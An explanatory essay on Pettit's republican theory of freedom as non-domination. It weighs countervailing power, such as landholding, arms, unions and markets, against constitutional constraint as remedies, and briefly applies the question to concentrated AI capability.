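# Countervailing Power and Constitutional Constraint as Routes to Freedom from Domination

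## What is domination, and what are the two remedies?

In political philosophy, a person is dominated when another agent has the power to interfere in their choices at will and with impunity, even if the agent never uses it. The idea goes back to the ancient Roman contrast between the *liber*, or free person, and the *servus*, a slave who lived under a *dominus*, or master. Machiavelli, seventeenth-century English writers such as John Milton, and leaders of the American Revolution all drew on this contrast. In the late twentieth century, the historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit revived it as a theory of freedom. Their theory, usually called republican (unrelated to any present-day party), equates freedom with non-domination, which means that nobody has uncontrolled power over you. Its adherents can choose between two broad remedies for domination. People can acquire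 enough power to resist or deter one another, or they can set up an authority to protect them all and find a way to bind it.

The standard illustration of domination is the slave of a kindly master. The master may whip him whenever he likes, with the law on his side, but leaves him alone out of good nature or laziness. Isaiah Berlin, whose lecture on two concepts of liberty set the terms of the modern debate, described a common view that people are free to the extent that others do not interfere with them. On this view, the slave is fairly free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* points out the awkward implications that the slave of a kind master is freer than the slave of a brutal one, and that a slave who learns to read his master's moods and please him becomes freer over time, even though the master keeps all his power.

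Republicans hold that a slave is unfree because of his position. Whatever he does, he needs his master's permission, which the master can withdraw at any time. Pettit told Persuasion, an online magazine, that for the Romans being free meant not having a "boss". In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), he uses the image of a doorkeeper. Berlin held that freedom requires all the doors before a person to be open, and Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who can shut one at his own discretion. Such a doorkeeper has what Pettit calls standby control over the person's choice, even if he never touches a door.

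### Pettit's three conditions

Pettit gave his first full definition of domination in *Freedom as Antipower* (1996; published in Portuguese as *Liberdade como antipoder*, 2010). One party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices open to the other.

Interference is a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's situation of choice. A person can interfere by removing an option, penalizing it, threatening to penalize it, or deceiving or manipulating someone about the options. Accidents do not count, and neither do bribes or rewards, because a person who can refuse an offer still has the original options. Interference need not be immoral, and Pettit includes deliberately occupying the only telephone box to stop someone else from making a call, even if the occupier is within his rights. An omission can also count,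 as when a pharmacist refuses without good reason to sell an urgently needed drug, or will sell it only on extortionate terms.

For Pettit, the capacity to interfere must be ready for use, which rules out powers that someone might develop one day. A crowd that could crush a person if it organised itself has only "virtual" domination over him. "With impunity" means that the interferer loses nothing. The victim cannot hit back, nobody punishes the act, and nobody can demand a justification. "At will" means that he can begin when he pleases, without needing some independent circumstance to permit it. Both conditions are rarely met in full outside slavery and despotism, but Pettit finds high degrees of them in the husband whose neighbours at most mildly disapprove when he beats his wife, and in the employer who can dismiss staff on a whim.

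Because the definition refers only to "certain choices", domination can vary in extent as well as in intensity. An employer may dominate a worker at work but not at home. Consent at the outset does not remove domination, which is why republicans have consistently rejected the slave contract, in which someone sells himself into another's power.

Pettit argued in 1996 that a master's harmless inclinations alone do not reduce his domination. But if the master acknowledges a code of honour to which others can hold him, he can no longer interfere with complete impunity, and the domination is somewhat less intense.

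*Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit 2019) condenses this into one definition. A person is free in a choice to the extent that no other person or organised group has an "uncontrolled ability to interfere voluntarily" in it. "Uncontrolled" means only that nothing outside the power-holder's own will governs the power. It replaces the older word "arbitrary", which readers kept taking to mean "unjust" or "unpredictable". In Pettit's example of a controlled power, Bob holds the keys to Andrea's drinks cupboard, and she has told him to return them only at twenty-four hours' notice. If she asks for them tonight and he refuses, he interferes with her but does not dominate her, because he answers to her for how he interferes.

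Critics, among them Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that non-domination is just secure non-interference. Symbols make the difference clearer. Let P(w) be the probability that the master is in mood w, and P(N | w) the probability that he leaves the slave alone in that mood. Expected non-interference is the sum of P(w) × P(N | w) over all moods, which is close to 1 if the master is kind enough that his cruel moods are rare. Non-domination requires a high P(N | w) in every mood, even the unlikely ones. Suppose a master is cruel one day in a thousand, always interferes on that day and never interferes on any other. The slave's expected non-interference is 0.999, but he has no protection on the cruel day. Lovett and Pettit accept that total protection is impossible. They consider protection sufficient if B's ability to interfere gives A no reason for fear or deference, so that A can look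 B in the eye.

The more damaging objection is that the definition is too broad. It seems to cover anyone strong enough to overpower a weaker person, anyone persuasive enough to talk the gullible out of their savings, and any carer who could throw her patient down the stairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* reports Marilyn Friedman's proposal to count only actual or attempted interference, but then a wife who avoids her husband's temper by flattering him would no longer count as dominated. A better reply is to define "capacity" socially, as what someone can do without sanction. Laws against abuse leave the carer physically able to harm her patient but make doing so risky for her. On this reading, most strong people in a decently governed town dominate nobody, and the words "with impunity" in the 1996 definition already suggest this reading. It also explains how a remedy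 can work without taking away anyone's strength, by attaching sanctions to its use.

Ian Shapiro's case of the playground bully is harder to answer. The bully could beat any smaller child, but everyone knows that he beats only the black children. It seems odd to say that he dominates the white children just as much. A republican can reply that all the children are exposed and that the black children suffer a further wrong, but this reply works only if domination is not the only evil politics must address.

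### Private and public domination

Pettit revived the Roman terms *dominium*, for domination by other private parties, and *imperium*, for domination by the state. His most recent statement, *Domination and Subordination* (2026), uses the words "horizontal" and "vertical" for the two. His example of horizontal domination is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking for or against the government but indulgently lets her speak at election time, which he writes gives her latitude but not liberty.

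An empire that rarely interferes in its colony is the public counterpart of the kindly master. Joseph Priestley wrote in 1769 that if the English could compel the American colonists to pay one penny, they could use the same power to compel them to pay their last. If the colonists win independence and their new government passes more laws than the empire did, they face more interference than before. Republicans still consider them freer, provided they control that government.

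Domination by a firm counts as private domination. Pettit holds that a dominator must be an agent, which can be a corporate agent but not a mere system or network. Other theorists hold that an ideology or a set of institutions can dominate with no particular agent behind it. Lovett and Pettit partly agree, saying that laws and customs dominate in a derived sense because they usually give dominators their power, as the Fugitive Slave Act did for slaveholders.

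### The two remedies

The 1996 article describes both remedies, and Pettit named them a year later in his book *Republicanism*. He first rejects a third option, giving the powerless power over their masters, because it would only change who is dominated.

Reciprocal power is the remedy in which the parties' resources become equal enough for each to defend itself or deter the other. If X and Y can each punish the other's interference, neither can interfere with impunity, so neither dominates. Two opposed powers can cancel, so power in this sense is not a fixed quantity that people can only share out more or less fairly. How much equality this takes depends on the definition of domination. The philosopher MacRae argues in *Does domination require unequal power?* that a theory of domination must require unequal power, separately from any requirement that the power be arbitrary. If he is right,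 parties with truly equal power cannot dominate each other, whatever else they do to each other. On Pettit's account, the test is whether Y could respond with significant consequences for X.

Constitutional provision is the remedy in which an authority removes private parties' power to interfere at will. If a court and a police force will reliably punish X for interfering with Y, X loses his power over Y without Y having to become stronger. The authority interferes with X through its laws and penalties, but Pettit holds that it gains no dominating power over him so long as it cannot interfere at will and with impunity, which he concedes is a big condition. He still leans towards this remedy. In a footnote, he mentions the view that people would do best with a minimal state and a decentralised spread of power, each relying on his own kind of power to resist the rest, but says he is not inclined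 to give it much credit.

Antipower, the word in the article's title, is Pettit's term for what comes into being as domination is reduced, by whatever means, and no new domination takes its place. It is a real kind of power, since those who have it can command non-interference and need not rely on luck, cunning or charm to get it. But they may have it because a court protects them rather than because they could win a fight. Antipower is therefore wider than reciprocal power, though the two are easy to confuse. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, for instance, explains antipower as something that allows people to exercise reciprocal power over the individuals and institutions that govern their lives.

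Pettit lists three kinds of institution that may produce it, and leaves it to empirical research to find which mixture works best:

- Protective institutions shield people from the resources of the powerful. His examples are a criminal justice system, a defence force that does not itself threaten the population, and a rule of law that no majority can alter at will.
- Regulatory institutions limit how the powerful use what they have. Elections, limits on terms of office and the separation of powers do this to governments; rules against unfair dismissal, monopoly and insider dealing do it to the economically strong.
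- Empowering institutions give the weak resources of their own, through schooling, transport and communications, social security, medical insurance and legal aid.

Only the last of these comes close to equalising capacities, and even then a welfare state usually provides it, so the remedy that looks most like reciprocal power often depends on a public authority. Public authority also depends on reciprocal power. Pettit thinks that informal bodies such as trade unions, consumer movements and women's groups often matter more than the formal measures do, and a union facing an employer is a clear case of reciprocal power.

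Pettit may have encouraged the confusion in the article by arguing that a society will generally have to equalise antipower to maximise it, because extra protection for a few makes them harder for everyone else to resist. But this means equalising people's security against interference, and a frail pensioner and a heavyweight boxer can be equally secure under a law that protects both.

"Constitutional" also covers two different things, and a state can have either without the other. Constitutional provision is the authority, including courts and police, that protects private parties from one another. Constitutional constraint is the set of rules, divided offices and popular controls that keep that authority from interfering at will. A despot who disarmed every bully would supply provision without constraint, replacing private domination with public domination. A government that was tightly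 constrained but too weak to enforce its laws would leave employers and husbands as dominant as before. Constraining only the officials people deal with is not enough either. Pettit imagines a judge who has no discretion and applies a discriminatory law. The judge may dominate nobody, but the legislature that keeps the law in force does. Lovett and Pettit hold that the people must ultimately control the state that protects them, because they would otherwise live at its mercy.

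Some constitutional constraints are themselves forms of countervailing power, which is any power one party holds that limits another's. The term covers a court that can strike down a minister's order as well as two neighbours who deter each other.

The choice between these remedies matters for artificial intelligence because a few companies, the frontier developers, train and hold the most capable systems. Hamilton already finds domination in advertising and social media algorithms, whose users have few ways to hold the firms behind them accountable. A society that wanted to end such power could spread the capability among many independent holders or place the few who have it under public rules. Either course is riskier with a capability that lets its holders do serious harm than with ordinary wealth or strength.

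## How can matching power with power end domination?

Reciprocal power can reduce domination only if one person can escape it without someone else becoming dominated. In *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?*, Read calls power zero-sum if gains for some entail equivalent losses for others. In those terms, Pettit holds that power over other people is variable-sum, because total domination falls once two people can each punish the other for interfering.

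X and Y can match each other with different kinds of power. Pettit's list of the resources that give one person power over another includes physical strength, technical advantage, money, political authority, social connections and access to information. It also includes being the only doctor or police officer in the area, and having a reputation for being unreasonable, which helps someone drive a hard bargain. So a tenant whose sister edits the local newspaper may be able to match the power of a landlord with money.

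### Defence, deterrence and exit

Y can respond to X's power by defending herself, so that his attack fails; by deterring him, so that he suffers for an attack afterwards even if it succeeds; or by leaving, so that he can no longer reach her.

Deterrence is the easiest of these to put into numbers. Suppose A would gain 10 by interfering with B, and B has a 0.5 probability of imposing a loss of 30 on A. A's expected loss is 15, more than the gain, so A holds back. If the probability is only 0.2, the expected loss is 6 and A goes ahead. In general, a calculating A holds back when p × L > G, where G is A's gain, L is the loss B can impose and p is the probability that B imposes it. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 30, p has to be above one in three.

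That probability, p, depends on B finding out who interfered, being willing to retaliate and then succeeding. If the chances of these are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, p is about 0.5 and A holds back. If A can act in secret, so that B has only a 0.4 chance of identifying him, p drops to about 0.22. The expected loss is then less than 7 and A goes ahead, even though B is as willing and able to retaliate as before.

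Defence changes the other side of the inequality by reducing A's expected gain. A lock that stops half of all attempts cuts that gain from 10 to 5. If B also punishes failed attempts, even the weak threat, with an expected loss to A of 6, is now enough to deter A. Exit limits how much worse A can make B's position. If B would lose 4 by leaving, A can make B worse off by up to 4 before B does better to leave. A also loses something when B leaves, but only if B is hard to replace.

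B needs a margin of safety, because non-domination requires protection even when A is in an unusual mood. Suppose A would gain 20 from interfering when he is angry. The expected loss of 15 that stops him on an ordinary day would then be too small, and p would have to exceed two in three.

### What makes a threat work

Rough parity matters because B must be able to impose a loss that is large compared with A's gain. But equal strength is not enough, as the philosopher Andreas Schmidt's "Wild West" case shows. In MacRae's description of the case, everyone is such a good shot that whoever fires first will almost certainly kill, and nobody avenges or prosecutes the killing. Everyone has the same power, yet p is zero because the only person who would retaliate is dead. Parity has to exist after the first blow, and some technologies make that much harder than others.

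Schmidt concludes that the people in this town dominate one another. MacRae disagrees. He argues that if equals could dominate each other, domination would no longer mean subordination, mastery or being unable to look someone in the eye. The concept would also fail to identify what is wrong with the kindly master, and it would be harder to maintain that domination is always objectionable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also treats an imbalance of power as part of the basic idea. MacRae's definition preserves the connection between domination and status, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants to use equal power as a remedy, because it implies that equal power ends domination even in a town where everyone could still be shot.

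B must also know whom to punish. Pettit thinks people usually know who has power over them, because they have a pressing interest in finding out and because strength, money and office are hard to hide. His exception is manipulation behind the scenes. If someone secretly alters B's options or beliefs, B may not realise that there is anyone to retaliate against. A stranger who robs people in the dark is also hard to deter, though *Does a Mugger Dominate?* argues that a definition of domination that included him would be far too broad.

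B must also be willing to retaliate. Once A has interfered, retaliation does not undo the harm, and it may hurt B more than it helps her. If A expects B to hold back for this reason, the threat will not deter A. The threat is more credible between people who will go on dealing with each other, since B can protect herself in future by punishing A now. A reputation for being unreasonable also helps, because A cannot rely on B to do the sensible thing.

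Even a threat that works can take too many resources to maintain. Pettit imagines a bleak society in which people have secured themselves against domination, as in a state of nature, through schemes of self-protection that consume much of their resources. Hardly anyone dominates anyone else, but people have few choices left. He thinks legal protection for everyone could give them a wider range of undominated choices, or the same choices using fewer resources.

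### The balance of property

In *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656), the English republican James Harrington argued that a country's balance of power, and so its form of government, depends on who owns the land, because landowners can feed armies. If one man owns about three-quarters of the land, the country will be an absolute monarchy. If a nobility owns most of it, the nobles will share power with the king. If ownership is spread among the people, the country can be a commonwealth.

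Harrington therefore proposed an "agrarian law" that would break up large inheritances and limit each owner to land worth £2,000 a year. He estimated the annual value of all the land at £10 million, so it would always have at least 5,000 owners. The others could then match any army that a single owner raised.

This protects landowners from one another but does much less for their workers. Harrington excluded servants from citizenship because they depended on others for their living. Modern republicans worry about the same dependence. In *A Dialogue on Republicanism* (2021), which the philosopher Chrysostomos Mantzavinos wrote and Pettit approved, a student borrows Friedrich Hayek's point that a poor peasant can be free while a rich courtier is a servant. The Pettit of the dialogue replies that people without the resources to function in their society are likely to live in fear of how the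 rich will treat them if they speak their minds.

Pettit and Blenkinsop disagree about how equal property must be. Pettit asks for enough equality that people can look one another in the eye. Blenkinsop (2019), in *What Safeguards are Necessary to Guarantee Political Liberty as Non-Domination?*, calls this "loose" material equality and thinks it would not last, because large fortunes would give their owners enough political influence to wear down the safeguards Pettit relies on. Blenkinsop prefers "strict" material equality, under a form of socialism that keeps markets and voluntary exchange.

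Evidence from Chile supports Harrington's view of land and power but counts against his remedy. In *Land and Power* (2008), the economists Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson studied the country's introduction of an effective secret ballot in 1958. Before the reform, right-wing parties allied with the landowners did much better in places where more rural workers depended on a landlord. Afterwards the difference disappeared. Land had given landlords power over votes, as Harrington would have expected. But the secret ballot removed that particular power without any redistribution of land, because landlords could no longer tell whom to punish.

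### The armed citizenry

In Harrington's scheme, the landowners were also the soldiers. Machiavelli and many later republicans preferred a citizen militia to mercenaries or a standing army, partly because a ruler cannot easily use an army of citizens against the citizens. Private weapons might also deter private attackers, which matters most to people the police will not protect.

Makowsky and Warren (2023), in *Firearms and Lynching*, found that lynchings of Black residents fell as their access to firearms rose in the American South under Jim Crow, the system of racial segregation that lasted into the 1960s. They had no direct records of gun ownership, so they estimated access from the share of suicides committed with a firearm. State bans on pistols and the hiring of more white law officers reduced Black residents' access but had no comparable effect on white residents. To separate the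 effect of guns from other local differences, they combined these measures with changes in national gun prices. They quote the journalist and anti-lynching campaigner Ida B. Wells, who had resolved to fight to the death and felt that taking "one lyncher with me" would even up the score a little.

Wells could not have beaten a mob, but she could have made each member wonder whether he would be the one to die. Even a modest p might have mattered against lynching, because local courts imposed almost no other penalty. The same evidence shows how fragile the remedy was, since the white-controlled state could disarm the people who needed it. *Inequality, Anti-Republicanism, and Our Unique Second Amendment* traces the American constitutional right to bear arms to political inequality embedded in the constitution itself.

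The strongest objection is that guns make people dangerous to one another as well as to their oppressors. In *Firearms and Violence Under Jim Crow*, an earlier version of their research, Makowsky and Warren (2020) report that greater access to firearms today correlates with higher Black death rates. Causation could run the other way, because people may buy guns where they are already in danger. But Sharkey (2026), reviewing both causal and descriptive evidence, identifies the prevalence of guns and concentrated disadvantage as the two main sources of America's violent crime. Guns seem to have helped against mobs that the law left alone, but that is a poor reason to expect them to make neighbours safer from each other, especially in a quarrel where shooting first is an advantage.

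### Unions and large buyers

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith brought the idea of matched power into modern economics with *American Capitalism* (1952). In many American industries, a few large firms controlled the market, so competition among sellers was too weak to restrain them. Galbraith argued that customers and workers restrained them instead, because a powerful seller gives its customers a reason to become powerful too, and a powerful employer gives its workers a reason to organise. Sears, the retail chain, could buy tyres far below the going price because a manufacturer needed its custom. Unions had grown strong in steel, where the employers were strong. Galbraith called this "countervailing power" and thought governments should help groups such as farmers and unorganised workers acquire it.

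In terms of the earlier example, a union raises both L and p. A steel company hardly notices if one worker walks out, but a strike stops production, and a strike fund makes the threat credible by helping the workers bear the cost.

Opponents of laws that support unions have always objected that they restrict liberty. Anderson (2022) notes in *Equality and Freedom in the Workplace* that opponents present these laws as restrictions on workers as well as employers. "Right to work" laws, for instance, forbid contracts that require every employee to pay union dues, and their supporters defend them in the name of workers' freedom. A republican can answer that the freedom to negotiate alone with a much stronger employer is worth little. But a union can also have power over its members, which this answer does not address.

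A more serious problem is that two strong parties may reach agreements that harm others. Galbraith conceded that countervailing power fails during inflation, when employers can grant a wage rise and pass the cost on to their customers. Taylor (2013), in *Market Freedom as Antipower*, adds that when a union faces a single employer, wages depend on the relative bargaining power of the two sides. In the Nordic countries, where both unions and employers' associations are strong, he thinks flexible labour markets depend on each side's restraint in using its power. This is uncomfortable for republicans, because relying on such restraint is close to relying on a kindly master.

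Taylor also argues that unions can create domination where there was none. The National Labor Relations Act, the American law that protects collective bargaining, may have reduced domination in industries with few employers but increased it in industries with many. His example is public education, where he sees a vast number of school districts competing for mobile teachers while the teachers' unions coordinate across districts and states.

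Whether Taylor or Galbraith is right about a given industry thus depends on how much power its employers already have. Hospitals are a good test because even a large city may have only a few, and nurses cannot easily use their skills in other industries. In *Employer Consolidation and Wages* (2021), the economists Elena Prager and Matt Schmitt found that wage growth slowed after hospital mergers that greatly increased concentration, but only for workers with industry-specific skills. The slowdown was smaller where unions were strong. This supports Galbraith for concentrated markets, although wages are an imperfect measure of domination because a generous employer may still be able to treat its workers as it likes.

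### Markets and exit

Taylor would rather remove power from economic life than match it. He starts with the "monopsonist", an employer with no rivals for its workers. The Anaconda copper company in Butte, Montana, was close to being one. Suppose such a firm employs ten people at 100 a day and would have to offer 105 to attract an eleventh. If it pays everyone the same, the extra worker costs 155: her own 105 plus 5 more for each of the other ten. If she would bring in only 140, the firm will not hire her, even though she would work for 105. Pay is therefore lower, and jobs fewer, than under competition. Because workers have nowhere else to go, they are also exposed to their managers' whims, which in early industry extended to beatings and sexual exploitation.

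In a perfectly competitive market, by contrast, many employers bid for workers who can leave without losing anything. Supply and demand fix wages, so an employer cannot set them at will, and workers who are underpaid or mistreated will leave. Taylor concludes that competitive markets are antipower in exactly Pettit's sense, and compares them to a constitution that divides power so finely that nobody has any. The philosopher Gerald Gaus had thought republicans must be hostile to markets, since Pettit counts deliberately undercutting a rival's prices as interference. Pettit replies, and Taylor agrees, that the rival can match this power by cutting its own prices, down to the competitive level.

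Real labour markets are some way from this ideal. The economists Chen Yeh, Claudia Macaluso and Brad Hershbein, in *Monopsony in the US Labor Market* (2022), compared wages with what an additional worker would bring in at American manufacturing plants. On average, workers received about 65 cents of each extra dollar they generated, and the gap had widened sharply since the early 2000s. The Economic Policy Institute's *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on ‘Private Government’* describes this kind of employer power, known as monopsony, even where there are several employers, and warns against assuming that people who stay in their jobs are satisfied with them. It also points out that economists' optimistic accounts of work depend heavily on the assumption of full employment. When many people are looking for work, a worker who leaves loses a great deal, while the employer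 loses very little.

Such findings strengthen the philosopher Nien-hê Hsieh's case against relying on exit alone. Hsieh thinks workers also need a voice, meaning a right to contest decisions inside the firm. Taylor accepts this where competition isn't achievable, as it may not have been in Butte, but wants it to remain the exception, because detailed regulation of workplaces would need a state strong enough to dominate people itself. He also compares accepting a job to ordering *omakase*, a meal chosen by the chef. The diner gives the chef discretion but is not dominated, because she expects to benefit and can eat elsewhere next time.

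The comparison works only if workers can change jobs without losing much. A disappointed diner loses the price of a dinner, whereas a worker who leaves a bad job may lose her income and have to move house. Taylor knows this and proposes relocation vouchers, grants for starting a business and perhaps an unconditional basic income. But he would also let employers dismiss staff without giving a reason. If competition turned out weaker than he hopes, workers would have given up protection against dismissal without fully gaining the protection that competition was meant to provide.

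Some socialists argue that even a generous exit option would not end domination. *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination* argues that capitalists dominate workers who can easily leave a particular firm, and even workers whose basic income allows them to give up employment. This is hard to reconcile with Pettit's test, which requires a dominator to be an identifiable agent with the power to interfere. A worker who can live without any employer may still face an unjust economy, but it is less clear which agent dominates her.

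Taylor admits that his markets also depend on public authority. A state has to enforce contracts, break up cartels and pay for the grants that make leaving affordable, and it can do these jobs badly. LPE Project's *How Contemporary Antitrust Robs Workers of Power* complained that American antitrust agencies had never stopped a merger because of its effect on workers, while the Federal Trade Commission had prosecuted groups of workers for acting together. The first half of that complaint is now somewhat out of date. In 2022 the government won a federal court ruling that blocked the publisher Penguin Random House from buying Simon & Schuster, a rival bidder for authors' books, on the ground that the merger would reduce competition for those books and so lower authors' advances.

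## Why did Pettit think matched power needs a constitution?

Unions, markets and small landholdings all need a public authority, if only to enforce contracts or break up large estates. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit gives a more general reason for needing one. He accepts that reciprocal power would end domination if everyone could fend off any interference from anyone else, but he thinks people's resources are rarely equal enough for that. Usually the most they can do is retaliate, which is itself interference, so people who keep the peace by threatening one another remain exposed to interference from one another. An authority that had to serve their shared interests could take away their power over each other without dominating them.

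McBride (2015), in *Freedom as non-domination*, describes Pettit as a consequentialist about freedom, meaning that he wants the state to promote non-domination actively. Pettit therefore needs to show only that people would be more secure with an authority than without one, even if matched power gives them some protection. Some steps in his argument support that conclusion much better than others.

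### Why equal resources do not last

The obvious objection is that people do not need equal resources. *Democracy, Domination and the Distribution of Power* argues that political equality requires a society to remove only the severe economic inequalities that give rise to domination. Pettit's own test in 1996, whether the weaker party can punish the stronger one for interfering, also requires much less than equality.

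But every pair of people would have to meet even this lower standard. A village of 100 people contains 4,950 pairs, and one weak person is enough to make 99 of them fall short. People also gain and lose resources through illness, inheritance and luck. Equal possessions may not even give people equal power, because Pettit also counts how ready people are to use what they have. If two brothers are equally strong but one of them will fight over anything, the other will probably give way.

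Somebody therefore has to keep restoring the balance. Harrington relied on an agrarian law to do this. Neighbours could try to do it themselves, but agreeing on who had fallen behind, collecting resources from everyone else and overruling those who refused would make them very like a government.

This supports Pettit's claim that parity is unstable, but it does not show that constitutional provision is needed. An authority could just redistribute resources and leave people to protect themselves with what they receive. To rule that out, Pettit has to show that people with roughly equal resources would still protect themselves badly.

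### Why most people can only hit back

Pettit thinks that even when resources are fairly equal, most people could not block an attack and could at best punish it afterwards. This is plausible for violence and for damage to a reputation, both of which are easier to inflict than to block.

The argument is less plausible elsewhere. The secret ballot gave Chilean farm workers a real defence, and a worker with several other job offers can leave. Pettit knows this, since he wrote in 1996 that employers dominate their workers where there are no other openings and no suitable controls, such as a vigilant union might provide. But his 1997 argument considers only defending and hitting back, not leaving.

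Still, the Chilean workers owed their defence to a law, and exit protects only people who can leave. Pettit's 1996 examples of dominators include parents in a society that does not protect children from abuse, and jailers who can make prisoners' lives hell. A child cannot match her father's strength, punish him or find another family, and a prisoner is in much the same position. No feasible transfer of resources would change that. Pettit's case is strongest for these people, because only a third party can protect them.

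### Does mutual deterrence leave both sides dominated?

Pettit's claim that retaliation is interference follows from his definition of interference. In his 2024 chapter on republican freedom, he explains that a penalty replaces one option with another. When B threatens to burn A's barn if he burns hers, A loses the option of burning her barn and keeping his own. B has deliberately made A's situation worse, and this is interference even if she has good reasons for it. Pettit had already held in 1996 that stopping someone from interfering with a third person is also interference.

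It is harder to show that the threat leaves A dominated. Suppose two farmers share a valley. The upstream farmer can cut off the downstream farmer's water, and the downstream farmer owns the only road to market and can close it to the upstream farmer. The reasoning of the 1996 article implies that neither dominates the other, because each can punish the other for interfering, but the reasoning of the 1997 book implies that both are still dominated, because each is still exposed to what the other might decide to do.

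The upstream farmer can leave the water alone and still be punished, because the downstream farmer decides for herself whether he has taken it. If the stream runs low in a dry summer, she may blame him instead of the weather and close the road. A defender of deterrence can reply that his position seems no worse than that of a citizen who can stay out of prison by obeying the law. John Locke gave the classic answer in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), where he complained that people without a government are judges in their own cases.

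The upstream farmer might be able to respond to a road closure by cutting off the water completely. If he can, she will hesitate to close the road even when he really has taken her water, so her threat protects her less. If he can't, her threat protects her well, but he is at the mercy of her judgement. The threats that best protect each farmer are the ones that are easy to carry out, and these are also the most dangerous to an innocent neighbour.

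In the third chapter of his 1997 book, Pettit names three burdens that come with domination: "uncertainty, strategy, and subordination" (quoted in Kelly's 1999 review). Mutual deterrence largely relieves the farmers of subordination, since neither has to bow to the other. They still face uncertainty and strategy, because each must keep guessing how the other will read events and plan accordingly. This is better than living under a master, but much less than most republicans want.

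Pettit judged matched power more harshly in 1997 than in 1996, mainly because he changed his definition of domination. The 1996 definition required impunity, which mutual deterrence removes. In 1997 he defined domination as "a power of interference on an arbitrary basis". As Kelly explains, interference in the 1997 book is arbitrary unless it tracks people's shared interests, as they themselves judge them. The downstream farmer's threat gives her neighbour a reason not to cut off the water, but it does not make either of them track the other's interests. Pettit already leaned towards a constitutional authority in 1996, and he kept that preference when the new definition changed his account of what is wrong with matched power.

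Pettit has since partly reversed this position. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he writes that "arbitrary" descriptively means "unchecked" or something similar. The road is a check on the upstream farmer, so mutual deterrence again reduces domination under this definition. It does so most when both farmers know in advance what will count as an offence. If they don't, his 1997 objection still applies.

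### What a protecting authority adds

The authority Pettit describes in 1997 both prevents attacks and takes over punishment, so people can no longer punish interference on their own judgement. In the valley, a court would decide whether the upstream farmer had taken too much water, and neither farmer would need to threaten the other.

The court's orders would still interfere with both of them. McBride gives the example of a law against arbitrary dismissal, which restricts employers but protects their workers from domination. Pettit has to explain why the employers have not acquired a master of their own. The 1997 book distinguishes between things that "condition" a person's freedom by reducing what he can do, as a natural obstacle does, and things that "compromise" it by giving another agent control over him. A law that tracks the interests of everyone it governs, including employers, conditions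 their freedom without compromising it.

The argument then depends on whether an authority can be made to track people's interests, and Kelly is not convinced that it can. The protections she finds in the book include the rule of law, a division of powers, a bill of rights and limits on what a majority may change. She asks what ensures that the people who make and apply these rules will track everyone's interests as each person judges them. One of Pettit's answers is that whether a faction has captured a law is a matter of fact. Kelly replies that a law could be free of factional influence and still promote interests that some people would not recognise as their own.

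Pettit's fuller answer is that people need procedures through which they can contest what the authority does and receive a reasonable response. Kelly finds this idea interesting but thinks it may require less democracy than Pettit wants. She points to John Rawls's description of a decent but undemocratic society, in which officials consult representatives of every group and everyone can contest decisions. Such a society seems to guard against domination without giving its members an equal say in government.

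Pettit later revised the theory in a way that partly answers this objection. On the newer account, the people subject to an authority must control it, and it is not enough for the authority to make good decisions. McBride thinks the revisions in *On the People's Terms* (2012) give a much larger role to something like collective autonomy, the ideal of citizens jointly governing themselves, from which Pettit had earlier tried to distance his theory. If McBride is right, the authority can remove private power without dominating people only in a fairly demanding kind of democracy. That makes the premise more credible, but it also means fewer actual states satisfy it.

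Pettit also holds the two remedies to different standards. He rejects reciprocal power because people can rarely achieve it in its ideal form, but when he introduced the other remedy in 1996, he described an "ideal" constitutional authority. Real police officers take bribes, and real legislatures fall under the influence of the rich. Ida B. Wells, for example, had good reason to trust a gun more than a Southern sheriff. A fair comparison would be between imperfect deterrence and imperfect government, and it is far from obvious that government would do better everywhere.

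Pettit also cannot avoid this comparison by appealing to the definition of domination. The members of a state, including its soldiers and judges, could turn cruel, just as the members of a stateless society could. So if a stateless society must contain domination, however kind its members are, merely because nothing would stop them if they turned cruel, then a state must contain it too.

Pettit's better reply is that institutions can improve the odds, so the second part of his book covers constitutional and democratic design and the regulation of officeholders. His preference for constitutional provision is only as well founded as the separate claim that those institutions can control the state.

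Some liberals would accept all of this but deny that it has anything to do with a special republican idea of freedom. Kelly notes that anyone who wants to make interference less likely has reason to support the same courts and bills of rights. She may well be right about the overlap, but it does not weaken the case for a constitution, which can appeal to people who disagree about what freedom is.

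### Where law is essential and where norms may do

Pettit's 2026 paper separates two roles of law that the earlier argument had largely treated as one. He writes that law is always needed to define people's basic liberties but may not always be needed to defend them.

The basic liberties are the choices that people need to flourish in their society, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house and making contracts. They differ between societies and periods. To be available to everyone, they must also be "compossible", meaning that each person can exercise any of them while everyone else exercises theirs. An unlimited freedom to use the stream fails this test because one farmer could drain it, but a right to half the water meets it. Constitutions and statutes can set out such liberties in fairly general terms, but Pettit thinks judges will have to keep working out the details in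 particular cases.

The liberties can be defended in more varied ways. People need only enough security to look one another in the eye. Some forms of interference impose such trivial penalties that nobody needs protection from them. Against others, Pettit thinks social norms, the desire for esteem or the prospect of ostracism may be enough to restrain the powerful, such as the richer members of a society. He adds that this restraint must be evident to others. If the rich privately fear disgrace but nobody else can tell, other people still have reason to defer to them.

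Pettit makes the point partly in reply to Niko Kolodny, a philosopher who thinks politics should focus on subordination, or ranking below others in a social hierarchy. Kolodny says that republicans are at bottom concerned with "insulation from encroachment". Pettit says he sees no basis for this. The aim is equal standing, which does not require total insulation by law.

Pettit wrote about norms long before his 2026 paper. His 1996 article gave informal movements a large role, and Kelly reports that in his 1997 book he expected civil norms to censure the conditions that allow domination in private life. She asked how republicans would deal with domination that the law should not touch, perhaps through education, social services or incentives. She also worried that a society which censured every unequal relationship would be intolerant of many religions and cultures. The 2026 paper explains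 the purpose of norms more clearly, but Kelly's worry about intolerance applies equally to it.

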